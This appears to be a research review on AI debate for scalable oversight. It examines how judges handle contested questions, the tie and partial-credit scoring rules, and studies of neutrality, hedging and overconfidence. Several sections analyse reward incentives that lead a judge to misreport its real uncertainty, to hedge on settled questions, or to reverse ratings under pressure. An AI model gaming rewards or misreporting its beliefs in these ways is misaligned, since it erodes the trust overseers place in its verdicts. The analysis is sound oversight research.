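If the judge had narrowed its report to 50% to 60%, a draw of w = 0 would make the developers act on 60% instead of the 70% that its real range would have given. Under other draws, a false lower end would also change the figure they act on. Singh and colleagues prove that if every weight is possible, only reporting the true range gives the judge the best average score. This is consistent with the 2012 theorem because the score now depends on a random draw as well as on the report and the outcome.

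The proof assumes that the judge applies the announced method to its own uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, since it reinforces whatever earned the most reward. Suppose 55% of theories resembling the one about the plates turn out to be true, and the judge can't tell them apart. A report of exactly 55% earns the most on average for every weight the developers could draw. Training would shrink the judge's reported range to 55%, however reasonable its doubts were. Nobody has tested the method on AI judges in a debate.

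*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach from the same group's 2012 theorem. It keeps an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and examines which forecasts an imprecise forecaster would find acceptable. Such a forecaster could be a judge with two sets of standards, one giving 40% and the other 70%, and nothing in between. Which forecasts are acceptable depends on how the forecaster makes decisions.

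| The judge accepts a forecast if | Forecasts it accepts under the Brier score |
|---|---|
| it is the best forecast under at least one of the judge's probabilities | 40% and 70% |
| no other forecast is better under all of the judge's probabilities | Everything from 40% to 70% |
| its worst expected penalty is as low as possible | 50% |

Only the decision rule in the first row, called E-admissibility, recovers the judge's actual view. The cautious rule in the last row gives a single number that matches neither set of standards. With the Brier score, it gives 50% whenever the range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of the range closest to 50%. An AI judge that had learned to avoid its worst case would therefore seem evenly undecided on many questions where it had more specific views.

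Schervish and colleagues show how to recover a set of probabilities from the forecasts a judge accepts. They do not reward the judge for reporting that set, so developers would still need another way to train the judge to report it honestly.

The judge could sometimes replace the range with a conditional verdict, reporting that the theory has a 40% probability under one set of standards and 70% under the other. Developers would then have to check whether each number follows from its standards. They should not score the numbers against the eventual truth about *Stegosaurus*, because that would push both towards the same value. A conditional verdict would not help a judge whose range reflects only thin evidence, because that judge would have no separate sets of standards to report.

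## How AI debaters and judges behave on questions without an agreed answer

A scheme that rewards debaters for ties needs a judge that declares a tie when one is warranted. Several researchers have observed AI debaters and judges on contested questions. None trained the debaters on the verdicts, so their results describe the models developers would start from, before debate training.

### Seven kinds of disagreement

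The broadest test of AI judges on such questions is Meta's *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025). It uses about 900 questions from ten datasets, sorted into seven categories by the source of the disagreement. Each question has two possible answers. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions where neither answer had more than 70% of the votes.

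The table gives an example from each category. The last two columns show the average results of five models, first when they answered the question themselves and then when they judged a debate on it.

| Category | Example | Neutral when answering | Ties after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Should doctors leave one patient paralysed to save four others from paralysis? | 64% | 22% |
| Causal ambiguity | If a father is late and a neighbour drives his son home, did the father cause the boy's injury in a crash? | 41% | 21% |
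| Linguistic inference | Which of two hypotheses explains how a short story got from its beginning to its ending? | 29% | 24% |
| Known unknowns | Are there parallel universes? | 91% | 34% |
| Subjective topics | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | 94% | 54% |
| Controversial questions | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | 92% | 32% |
| Cultural and social norms | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? | 68% | 44% |

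The categories partly match the reasons for calling several answers defensible. For example, known unknowns are mostly questions with limited evidence, and many moral dilemmas depend on values.

### How often judges declare a tie

Each model worked in four ways, and all of them allowed a neutral result:

- As an answerer, it chose one of the two answers or a neutral option such as "debatable" or "both".
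- As a pointwise judge, it read a short argument for each answer separately and scored it out of ten. Equal scores counted as a tie.
- As a pairwise judge, it read the two arguments together and either picked the better one or declared a tie.
- In debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds. A third copy read the transcript and picked a winner or declared a tie.

These are the rates of neutral results, with each dataset counting equally.

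| Model | Answerer | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 39% | 6% | 33% |

Models were less neutral after a debate than when answering directly in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the four exceptions involve Llama 3.1 8B, whose neutrality rose on linguistic inference, one set of social norms and everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. The fourth is Llama 3.1 70B on linguistic inference. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may sometimes help these models recognise competing views. But Llama 3.1 8B may simply tie often as a judge, whatever the question. It declared ties in 45% to 75% of debates on every dataset,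 while its neutrality when answering directly ranged from 10% to 96%.

The fall from 70% to 33% makes debate look worse than it is. A judge has to evaluate arguments somehow, and the pairwise judges, which read two short arguments side by side without a debate, tied only 6% of the time. All five models tied more often after a debate. The experimenters took their prompts for the two conditions from different earlier studies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to think that debate itself makes judges more partisan.

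A neutral result also means something different in each role. An answerer that chooses "debatable" is making a claim about the question. The pairwise judge was told to decide which response was better, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It could pick one essay as better written and still, without contradiction, classify the question as open. Similarly, the pointwise judges often gave equal scores because both arguments were well presented. Their scores for the two sides differed by only about 1.1 points on average.

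A judge can declare a tie because both answers are poor. In an extra test with GPT-4o, the experimenters replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", and the pairwise judge declared a tie on 99% of the subjective questions, up from 22%. It rated both answers as too short to be good. A reward that counts every tie as a pluralistic verdict would treat these ties the same as ties between two excellent arguments.

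Models are also neutral more often when the prompt explicitly offers that option. As an answerer, GPT-4o was neutral on 85% of questions with conflicting evidence on the web when the prompt offered a neutral option, but on only 31% when it didn't. On the Reddit dilemmas, the rate fell from 73% to 21%. A judge may therefore declare far fewer ties when its instructions merely leave room for them than when the instructions list a tie as a possible verdict.

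All five models are now several generations old, so developers would have to measure these rates again for any judge they planned to use, in the exact format it would use. The format can change the rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, produced ties ten times as often when it scored arguments separately as when it compared them.

### Which questions deserve a tie

Radharapu and colleagues could compare the judges' verdicts with human ones on the moral, causal and linguistic questions. They counted a tie as half a vote for each answer and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of verdicts. Pairwise judges were more decisive than pointwise judges, and their verdicts were further from the human split.

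This measure favours ties on a benchmark of only divided questions. If people split 70 to 30, a judge that always ties has a divergence of 0.03 from them, and a judge that always picks the majority's answer has one of 0.17. A judge that picks each side half the time scores the same as one that always ties. The people in these datasets had no neutral option, so each person took a side even though the group was divided. The comparison shows that the judges' verdicts varied less than human opinion, but not how many of the questions deserved a tie.

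Radharapu and colleagues mostly labelled whole datasets, rather than individual questions, as lacking consensus, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a given question belongs. Their example is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Many people answer yes and many answer no, but a judge who weighs the historical evidence might reasonably refuse to call both answers defensible. The same problem would arise if someone added a question about the cause of global warming to the benchmark because the public is split on it.

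They also accept that a model should sometimes take a stand where people or legal systems disagree. For example, alcohol laws differ between countries, and developers may want a model to give the answer that applies where it operates. In this report's terms, that question calls for a conditional verdict, because a plain tie would leave out useful information.

### The judge matters more than the debaters

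The experimenters had models judge debates between other models to find out whether the debaters or the judge determined the tie rate. Each judge's tie rate stayed roughly the same whichever models had argued, and Llama 3.1 8B always declared the most ties. The debaters' size made no noticeable difference. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the debaters are. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because a judge could declare ties in a third of debates each time without declaring them in the same debates.

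*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a fixed stance because it repeated debates on the same question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, judged each of 145 subjective questions 24 times, with four models taking turns to argue both sides. On average, it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time. In consultancy, where the judge questioned a single model with no opponent, the figure was 77.7%, so adding an opponent did not make the judge's verdicts more varied.

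Some of this consistency may be justified. The questions included moral scenarios in which one option is fairly clearly better, and the experimenters had discarded every question on which rewording changed any of the four debaters' answers. This removed many of the questions on which a judge would be most likely to waver. Still, Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

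The experimenters also recorded each debater's answer before the debates began. All four debaters were more persuasive when arguing for their own answer. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told who had written them or which answer the writer had given, it tended to prefer those that went against the writer's own answer. It rated them as clearer, more relevant, and citing more evidence.

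Carro and colleagues take the persuasiveness result as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the debaters and the judge share many opinions because developers trained them on similar data. A debater arguing for its own view would then usually be arguing for the judge's view too, and could win with worse arguments. This would account for both findings, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Different judges made the two assessments, one by reading whole debates and the other by comparing single arguments.

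The leanings that Radharapu and colleagues noticed in their own judges also seem to follow patterns. In moral dilemmas, the judges often favoured saving the larger number of people. When scientific studies had mixed results, such as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer no. In disputes about American politics, they relied on constitutional precedent. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a debater rewarded by such a judge would learn the rule rather than the range of defensible answers.

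### When "unresolved" means that the standard doesn't apply

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a debate system for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Its judge, called the adjudicator, rules on each challenge one debater makes to another's claims, rather than on the question as a whole. It can rule that the critique is valid, that the rebuttal is valid, or that the exchange is unresolved.

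The adjudicator gives each side a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics. If the weights w_L and w_E add up to 1, a side's combined score is

w_L × (logic score) + w_E × (ethics score).

A side wins the exchange if its combined score is ahead by at least a set margin, which is 0.15 in the published examples. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

In the main experiment, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. OpenAI's o4-mini played both debaters and the adjudicator. Each configuration had ten debates of five rounds. All debates began from the same positions, and only the adjudicator's weights changed between configurations. The adjudicator's ethical standard was deontological, so it judged positions by duties and respect for persons.

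| Adjudicator's standard | Critique valid | Rebuttal valid | Unresolved | Debates won by Empiricist / Supernaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8 / 2 |
| Half logic, half ethics | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% | 10 / 0 |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% | 2 / 9 (one shared) |

Giovannelli and Kent say the figure jumped to 73.2% because both debaters mostly made logical points, such as whether brain activity that precedes a decision shows that the decision was determined. An adjudicator that considers only ethics has no basis for judging most of these points, so it scores the two sides about equally. The unresolved rulings show only that the exchange was irrelevant to the adjudicator's standard, so they are not evidence about whether both views of free will are defensible.

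Even the smaller rise, from 7.8% to 11.8%, does not necessarily reflect deeper uncertainty. When both sides have the same ethics score, giving ethics half the weight halves the logic gap. A side that is ahead by 0.2 on logic wins under the logic-only standard but leads by only 0.1 under the mixed one, so the exchange counts as unresolved.

One exchange shows how scoring debaters on both logic and ethics can hide which side had the stronger argument. The Supernaturalist asked why the Empiricist treated unexplained variation in brain recordings as measurement noise. The Empiricist described statistical checks, and the adjudicator accepted that these answered the question, scoring the Empiricist higher on logic, 0.8 to 0.6. But it scored the Empiricist lower on ethics, 0.3 to 0.5, on the grounds that denying free will undermines moral autonomy. That objection has no obvious bearing on whether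 the recordings contain noise, yet it left both sides on 0.55, and the adjudicator ruled the exchange unresolved.

The experiment covers one topic, one pair of debaters and one model, so the percentages may not generalise, but the mechanism behind them is simple enough that it could appear elsewhere. A judge that assessed debates only for kindness would probably declare a tie on Newcomb's problem, and also on a settled question such as the cause of global warming. Before rewarding an unresolved ruling, developers would need to have the judge state why the debate is unresolved, and to count "my standard doesn't apply" as no verdict.

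The system also keeps a performance score for each debater, which shows one way to assign rewards for such rulings. A valid critique scores +1 for the challenger and −1 for the defender. A valid rebuttal scores +1 for the defender and −0.5 for the challenger. An unresolved exchange scores +0.25 for the defender and 0 for the challenger, because Giovannelli and Kent regard surviving a challenge as a mild success.

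They use these scores only to measure performance, but training on them would create predictable incentives. Let p be the defender's chance of winning if the adjudicator has to decide. The defender expects 2p − 1 from a decision and gets 0.25 from an unresolved ruling, so it prefers an unresolved ruling when p is below 62.5%. The challenger expects 1 − 1.5p from a decision and prefers an unresolved ruling when p is above about 67%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so in any single exchange at least one side has a reason to press for a decision. An equal bonus for both debaters would not guarantee this.

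### How speaking order changes the verdict

Some debate systems have no separate judge and let the debaters look for agreement. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied this format with 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame for up to four rounds. Two of the five possible verdicts were pluralistic in a limited sense, because one blamed everyone and the other blamed no one.

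In one version, both debaters gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's reasons. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41%.

In the other version, the debaters spoke in turn, and GPT-4.1 became the most accommodating of the three. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement within one round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. In a statistical model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted to the debates, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict rose about ninefold for each debater that had already given it in the same round, while Claude's odds barely changed.

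The same model can therefore appear to keep its verdict or defer to others, depending on when it answers. If developers treated agreement between two AI judges as a sign that a question has one defensible answer, and disagreement as grounds for a tie, the order in which the judges answered could determine which verdict was rewarded. Developers could avoid this by having each judge commit to a verdict before seeing any others.

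When the prompt gave consensus the same importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. When instructed to concentrate on convincing their opponent, they changed their verdicts less often and reached consensus much less often.

When debaters began in disagreement and reached consensus, the overlap between the values they cited also grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This could be a problem for conditional verdicts, which depend on the debaters continuing to present different values. If one debater stops citing personal autonomy and adopts the other's emphasis on empathy, a judge reading the final statements may not realise that the answer depends on which value matters more.

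Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once and describe their models as already outdated, but speaking order also affects separate judges. In Carro and colleagues' debates, when the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. Running every debate in both orders would balance this advantage, but it would not correct for a judge that prefers the same answer regardless of order.

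### Debaters who both expect to win

Debaters could in principle help a judge find ties, since a debater that knows its case is no stronger than its opponent's has little to lose by saying so. Current models seem poor at noticing when their case is no stronger. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100.

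The AI debaters put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, and at 83.3% by the end. The average should be about 50%, since the two sides' chances should add up to about 100%. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average of 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

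Uncertainty about the opponent's ability does not explain this rise in confidence. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable, their average confidence that they would win still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. This statement also eliminated debates that ended with both sides above 75%.

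A debater that acted on these estimates would seldom ask for a tie. If a tie scores zero, asking for one makes sense only when the debater puts its chance of winning below 50%. A bonus of +0.5 for a tie raises that threshold to 75%, but in most of these debates both sides put their chances at 75% or higher. Overconfidence would at least make it harder for debaters to settle for a tie that the arguments don't justify.

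The effect may disappear with training, since a debater could learn to ask for ties while still claiming that it expects to win. Either way, developers should not use debaters' stated confidence to decide which debates are close.

### What these judges would teach

We can use the measured tie rates and leanings to estimate how well ties would keep a debater from learning the judge's favourite answer. Suppose again that the two answers to Newcomb's problem are equally well supported and that a tie gives zero reward. Suppose also that the judge chooses "one box" in 85% of the debates where it picks a winner, about as consistently as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its usual answer in Carro and colleagues' debates. The advantage of answering "one box" is then 0.7(1 − t), where t is the fraction of debates that end in a tie, compared with 0.2(1 − t) for the earlier 60 to 40 lean.

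| Tie rate | Where it comes from | Advantage of "one box" |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Average pairwise judge | 0.66 |
| 8% | Claude 3.5 Haiku after debate | 0.64 |
| 33% | Average judge after debate | 0.47 |
| 62% | Llama 3.1 8B after debate | 0.27 |

These figures combine separate experiments with different questions, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the judge that declares ties most often leaves an advantage of more than 0.2, which is what a judge with a 60 to 40 lean gives if it never declares a tie.

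Choosing a judge that declares more ties is a poor remedy unless the ties fall mainly on contested questions. The Meta benchmark can't test this because it has no comparison set of questions with one well-supported answer. If Llama 3.1 8B also declared ties in 62% of debates on the cause of global warming, the reward for defending the right answer would shrink by the same proportion as the advantage of "one box".

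It might help more to ask the judge whether each answer is defensible, instead of which debater did better, and to list "both" as a possible verdict. This resembles pointwise judging, which produced far more ties than pairwise judging, though partly because the judges were scoring presentation. In the game between a proposer and a critic, the judge would decide whether the claim "both answers are defensible" held up against the critic's objections. The judge would no longer have to declare a tie unprompted, but a judge that strongly favours one answer could still accept the critic's argument that this answer is clearly stronger. Nobody has tested either version on these benchmarks.

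Developers could also combine judges that lean in different directions. If one picks "one box" 85% of the time and another picks "two boxes" 85% of the time, their average gives neither answer an advantage. But if both pick "one box" 85% of the time, the advantage stays at 0.7, and models from different companies may well lean the same way. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, all three models initially judged that the person who had posted the dilemma was not to blame in more than half of the cases, although the researchers had picked those dilemmas because people disagreed about them.

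## Why the pluralistic verdict can become the safe answer

A pluralistic verdict is hard to get badly wrong. Even if one answer turns out stronger, the other may still be defensible, so developers may want to give a pluralistic verdict partial credit. That credit can make it the highest-scoring verdict even on questions where the judge thinks one answer has better support. Nobody has published a test of this incentive in debate training, but it follows from simple arithmetic, and people and language models both show related behaviour.

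### When partial credit pays for hedging

Suppose developers train a judge on questions where they already know the correct verdict. After one debate, the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A has better support, a 10% chance that B does, and a 30% chance that the two are balanced. A correct verdict earns 1. Naming the wrong winner earns 0, and so does naming any winner when the answers are balanced. Calling both answers defensible earns 1 if they are balanced and partial credit s if one is stronger. The judge's expected rewards are

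naming A: 0.6
naming B: 0.1
calling both defensible: 0.3 + 0.7s.

The pluralistic verdict has the highest expected reward when 0.3 + 0.7s is greater than 0.6, which means s must be above 3/7 (about 0.43). With half credit (s = 0.5), its expected reward is 0.65. The judge then does better by calling both answers defensible, even though it assigns a probability of 0.6 to A being stronger and only 0.3 to the two being balanced.

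If a is the probability that A is stronger and e the probability that the answers are balanced, the pluralistic verdict pays more than naming A when

s > (a − e) / (1 − e).

| Judge's belief: A stronger / B stronger / balanced | Credit above which the pluralistic verdict pays more |
|---|---|
| 45% / 15% / 40% | 0.08 |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 0.43 |
| 80% / 5% / 15% | 0.76 |
| 95% / 1% / 4% | 0.95 |

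A competent judge of the debate on global warming might hold the beliefs in the last row, and half credit would not lead it to hedge. But a judge that could not follow the evidence about the stratosphere might hold the beliefs in the second row. The formula depends only on what the judge believes, so half credit would lead this judge to hedge on a settled question because it had understood too little.

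Half credit also weakens the judge's reason to follow the debate. If 30% of the training questions are balanced, a judge that calls both answers defensible every time earns 0.65 on average. A judge that studies each debate, names a winner, and is right 60% of the time earns 0.60. A proposer who earns the same rewards for its claims would have the same incentive. This incentive adds to any reason the debaters have to prefer a tie.

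### Chow's rule

Engineers faced a similar choice when they designed machines to read printed characters. A machine could name a character or reject it as too unclear. Chow (1957) treated this as a decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. He published the general result, known as Chow's rule, in 1970.

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state when a classifier should reject, meaning decline to answer. The classifier receives a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. If the most likely category has probability p, naming it brings an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject when p is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should name a category only if p is above 0.8. Most research sets c below 0.5, so that rejecting is always better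 than giving an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

The classifier doesn't need an exact probability because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. It also makes the same decision at 79% as at 50%, which matters more for a debate judge. A machine that passes unclear characters to a clerk loses little by treating these two cases alike, but someone reading a verdict on Newcomb's problem would want to know whether the judge rated one answer as probably stronger or couldn't tell which was.

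A rejection also differs from a pluralistic verdict in that it makes no claim about the answer, so it earns the same reward whatever the truth is. "Both answers are defensible" is a claim, and it earns full marks if it is correct. Suppose the judge who puts 60% on A, 10% on B and 30% on both being defensible could say "I can't tell" for a fixed reward of 0.5. It would name A instead, for an expected reward of 0.6. But if the pluralistic verdict earns half credit when only one answer is right, its expected reward is 0.65, so the judge prefers it to naming A. The judge would therefore hedge on a question it would not decline to answer. A reader would probably take the verdict to mean that the arguments are balanced, which the judge thinks is only 30% likely.

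### Grading that rewards guessing

Giving no credit for doubt causes the opposite error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair response that contained invented details.

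A debate judge would come under the same pressure if developers trained it only on questions with one right answer, the kind most debate experiments use. A pluralistic verdict would never be fully correct on those questions, so without partial credit it would receive no reward. The judge would learn never to give one, even on Newcomb's problem.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be to give an answer. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentives as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining.

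Developers could therefore encourage hedging even if they give it no credit. Suppose a pluralistic verdict earns nothing when one answer is stronger, but the judge receives a penalty of L for naming the wrong winner or for naming any winner when the answers are balanced. The expected reward for the judge in the example is 0.6 − 0.4L for naming A and 0.3 for calling both answers defensible. The pluralistic verdict has the higher expected reward once L is above 0.75, and a penalty of that size is equivalent to partial credit of 0.43.

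The 2026 paper also shows how much the scoring rule affects whether caution looks worthwhile. The experimenters gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. In a cautious version, each model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The table shows each model's average score per question, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Score when each error costs 1 point |
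|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy score but raised its score when the scoring penalized errors. A developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the check, even though it reduced the number of false answers.

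*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is evidence that models respond to credit for abstaining, but it doesn't show that they would give pluralistic verdicts only where the arguments justify them.

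### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Developers could try to discourage hedging by also giving partial credit, u, to a judge that names one winner when the answers are balanced. Naming A would then give the judge in the example an expected credit of 0.6 + 0.3u. If s is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Credit for naming a winner when the answers are balanced (u) | Expected reward for naming A | Expected reward for calling both defensible |
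|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

At u = 0.5, the judge names A whenever it thinks A is more likely than not to be stronger. At u = 1, a pluralistic verdict never earns more reward than naming the likelier winner, however balanced the arguments are. Developers might accidentally set u that high, for example by accepting either answer to Newcomb's problem as correct. That would remove the incentive to hedge on global warming, but the judge would also have no reason to report that the arguments on Newcomb's problem were balanced.

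Other parts of training may already favour one error or the other. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research that found raters often prefer confident, fluent responses to hedged ones. A judge trained on such ratings would learn to sound decisive. But raters may also reward inoffensive responses, which would favour hedging on sensitive subjects. Developers would have to measure which tendency is stronger in their starting model.

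### How often models hedge

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, measured hedging on questions that they think should have one answer. They wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, all with an expected answer of yes, and asked them about each of 205 national and ethnic groups. One question was whether members of a group should have the right to a fair hearing.

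A response counted as hedging if it referred to an opposing view, whether it gave that view equal weight, played it down or only implied it. A response did not count if it strongly refuted the opposing view or only described how well a country protects the right in practice. Two AI raters classified each response, and both had to agree before it counted. Separately, the raters recorded whether the response affirmed the right.

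| Model | Groups for which it hedged at least once | Groups for which it failed to affirm a right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |

These are shares of groups, so they make hedging look more common than it was. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had hedged on only one of the 23 questions for each affected group, it would have hedged in about 1.2% of its responses. The true figure is somewhat higher, because certain models hedged on as many as six questions for some groups.

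Which questions the models hedged on matters more than how often they hedged overall. For four of the seven models, hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. In one case, a model plainly affirmed one group's right to return to its country, but when asked about another group, it set out arguments on both sides, including a government's concerns about security and national identity. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and on average the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections. Adding the words "given their history" to the question made every model hedge for more groups.

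These results suggest that a model may hedge because a subject is associated with political conflict, even if the question itself has a clear answer. A judge that does this might call both answers about the cause of global warming defensible because it had learned that people argue about the subject. Javed and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that hedging could be a side effect of training models to give responses that many different raters would consider harmless.

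Their standard is open to argument. They treat the Declaration as a consensus view that applies to everyone, so they count any hedging about who has these rights as a fault. They also say hedging may be desirable where several views are justifiable or the answer is uncertain. Their results therefore show how models behave when hedging is unwanted, but not how often models hedge correctly.

Recent evaluations of political even-handedness also score hedging. One of them, Paired Prompts, rates responses to political requests from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, used this test to examine how stable such ratings are. Nine AI judges rated responses and then faced challenges to their ratings. On the yes-or-no version of the hedging question, they reversed 12% of their ratings when the challenger expressed mild doubt, 54% when it claimed that independent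 reviewers disagreed, and 64% when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation.

The experimenters chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates would probably be lower on ordinary responses. The political items also have no agreed ratings, so nobody can say which reversals were mistakes. On the study's other tasks, which had known answers, successful pressure nearly always did more harm than good. If developers included a hedging score in the reward, they would have to keep debaters from arguing with the model that assigned it.

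### False balance in news and experiments

Journalists have long faced a similar temptation. A reporter who can't assess a scientific dispute can quote one person from each side, so neither side can complain of being ignored. Critics call this false balance when the evidence strongly favours one side.

In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published *Balance as Bias*, an analysis of 636 articles on global warming that ran in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Each article may have quoted its sources accurately, but together they made the scientific disagreement seem much larger than it was. The analysis didn't measure what readers came to believe.

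The psychologist Derek Koehler tested that effect in experiments published in 2016. Participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They had also seen the full count, so missing information can't explain the result.

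This is a problem for a verdict that states the strength gap as a number but gives each side equal space, because a reader may remember two comparable arguments and pay little attention to the number. Debate itself carries the same risk, because it normally gives both debaters the same number of turns, whatever the evidence. But equal time doesn't always mislead. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate. This may be because the debaters could answer each other, whereas Koehler's participants read only isolated comments.

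In experiments reported in 2022, the psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that false balance about climate change, which presents the two sides as comparable, lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Adding a weight-of-evidence statement, a statement of where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, reduced this effect. The equivalent in a debate verdict would be a sentence saying which answer the arguments favour, which a hedging judge leaves out.

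### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Until recently, a Scottish criminal court could return a verdict of guilty, not guilty or not proven. The last two had the same legal effect, since the accused went free either way. Scots law never clearly defined the difference between them. Many people took "not proven" to mean that the jury suspected guilt but had too little evidence to convict.

The largest experiment on the subject, which the Scottish Government commissioned and published in 2019, had 64 mock juries watch a filmed trial and deliberate. Some juries could choose "not proven", while others had only "guilty" and "not guilty". Jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, and juries that acquitted tended to choose it over "not guilty". Jurors disagreed about what "not proven" meant, and some treated it as a compromise that let them finish deliberating.

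These jurors received no reward for any verdict, so partial credit can't explain why the third option attracted them. An ill-defined middle verdict evidently appeals to people who would otherwise choose either of the other two. It may have helped some juries avoid settling their disagreement. A debate judge might use "both are defensible" the same way, especially if nobody had told it exactly what the phrase means.

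The comparison has limits. A criminal court deliberately favours acquittal by requiring the prosecution to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas neither side of Newcomb's problem has that burden. "Not proven" also means that one side failed to meet a standard, not that both sides have a defensible case. Fewer guilty verdicts could even be an improvement if the evidence was too weak to convict. The experiment shows that a third option changes decisions, but it can't show which decisions were right.

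The Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict, and courts stopped using it for new trials from January 2026. The same law raised the number of jurors needed to convict, out of fifteen, from eight to ten. Legislators thus expected that removing the middle option would affect the balance between the other two. Developers who remove ties from a debate should expect the same, since a judge that can't declare a tie must decide doubtful cases for one side.

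### The case for accepting some hedging

Overconfident verdicts also mislead people, and there is good evidence that current models are overconfident. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four models also answered questions that stated the scoring rule. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero in the ordinary version, which had no consistency check. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero. A judge this overconfident would do better by always taking the safe option.

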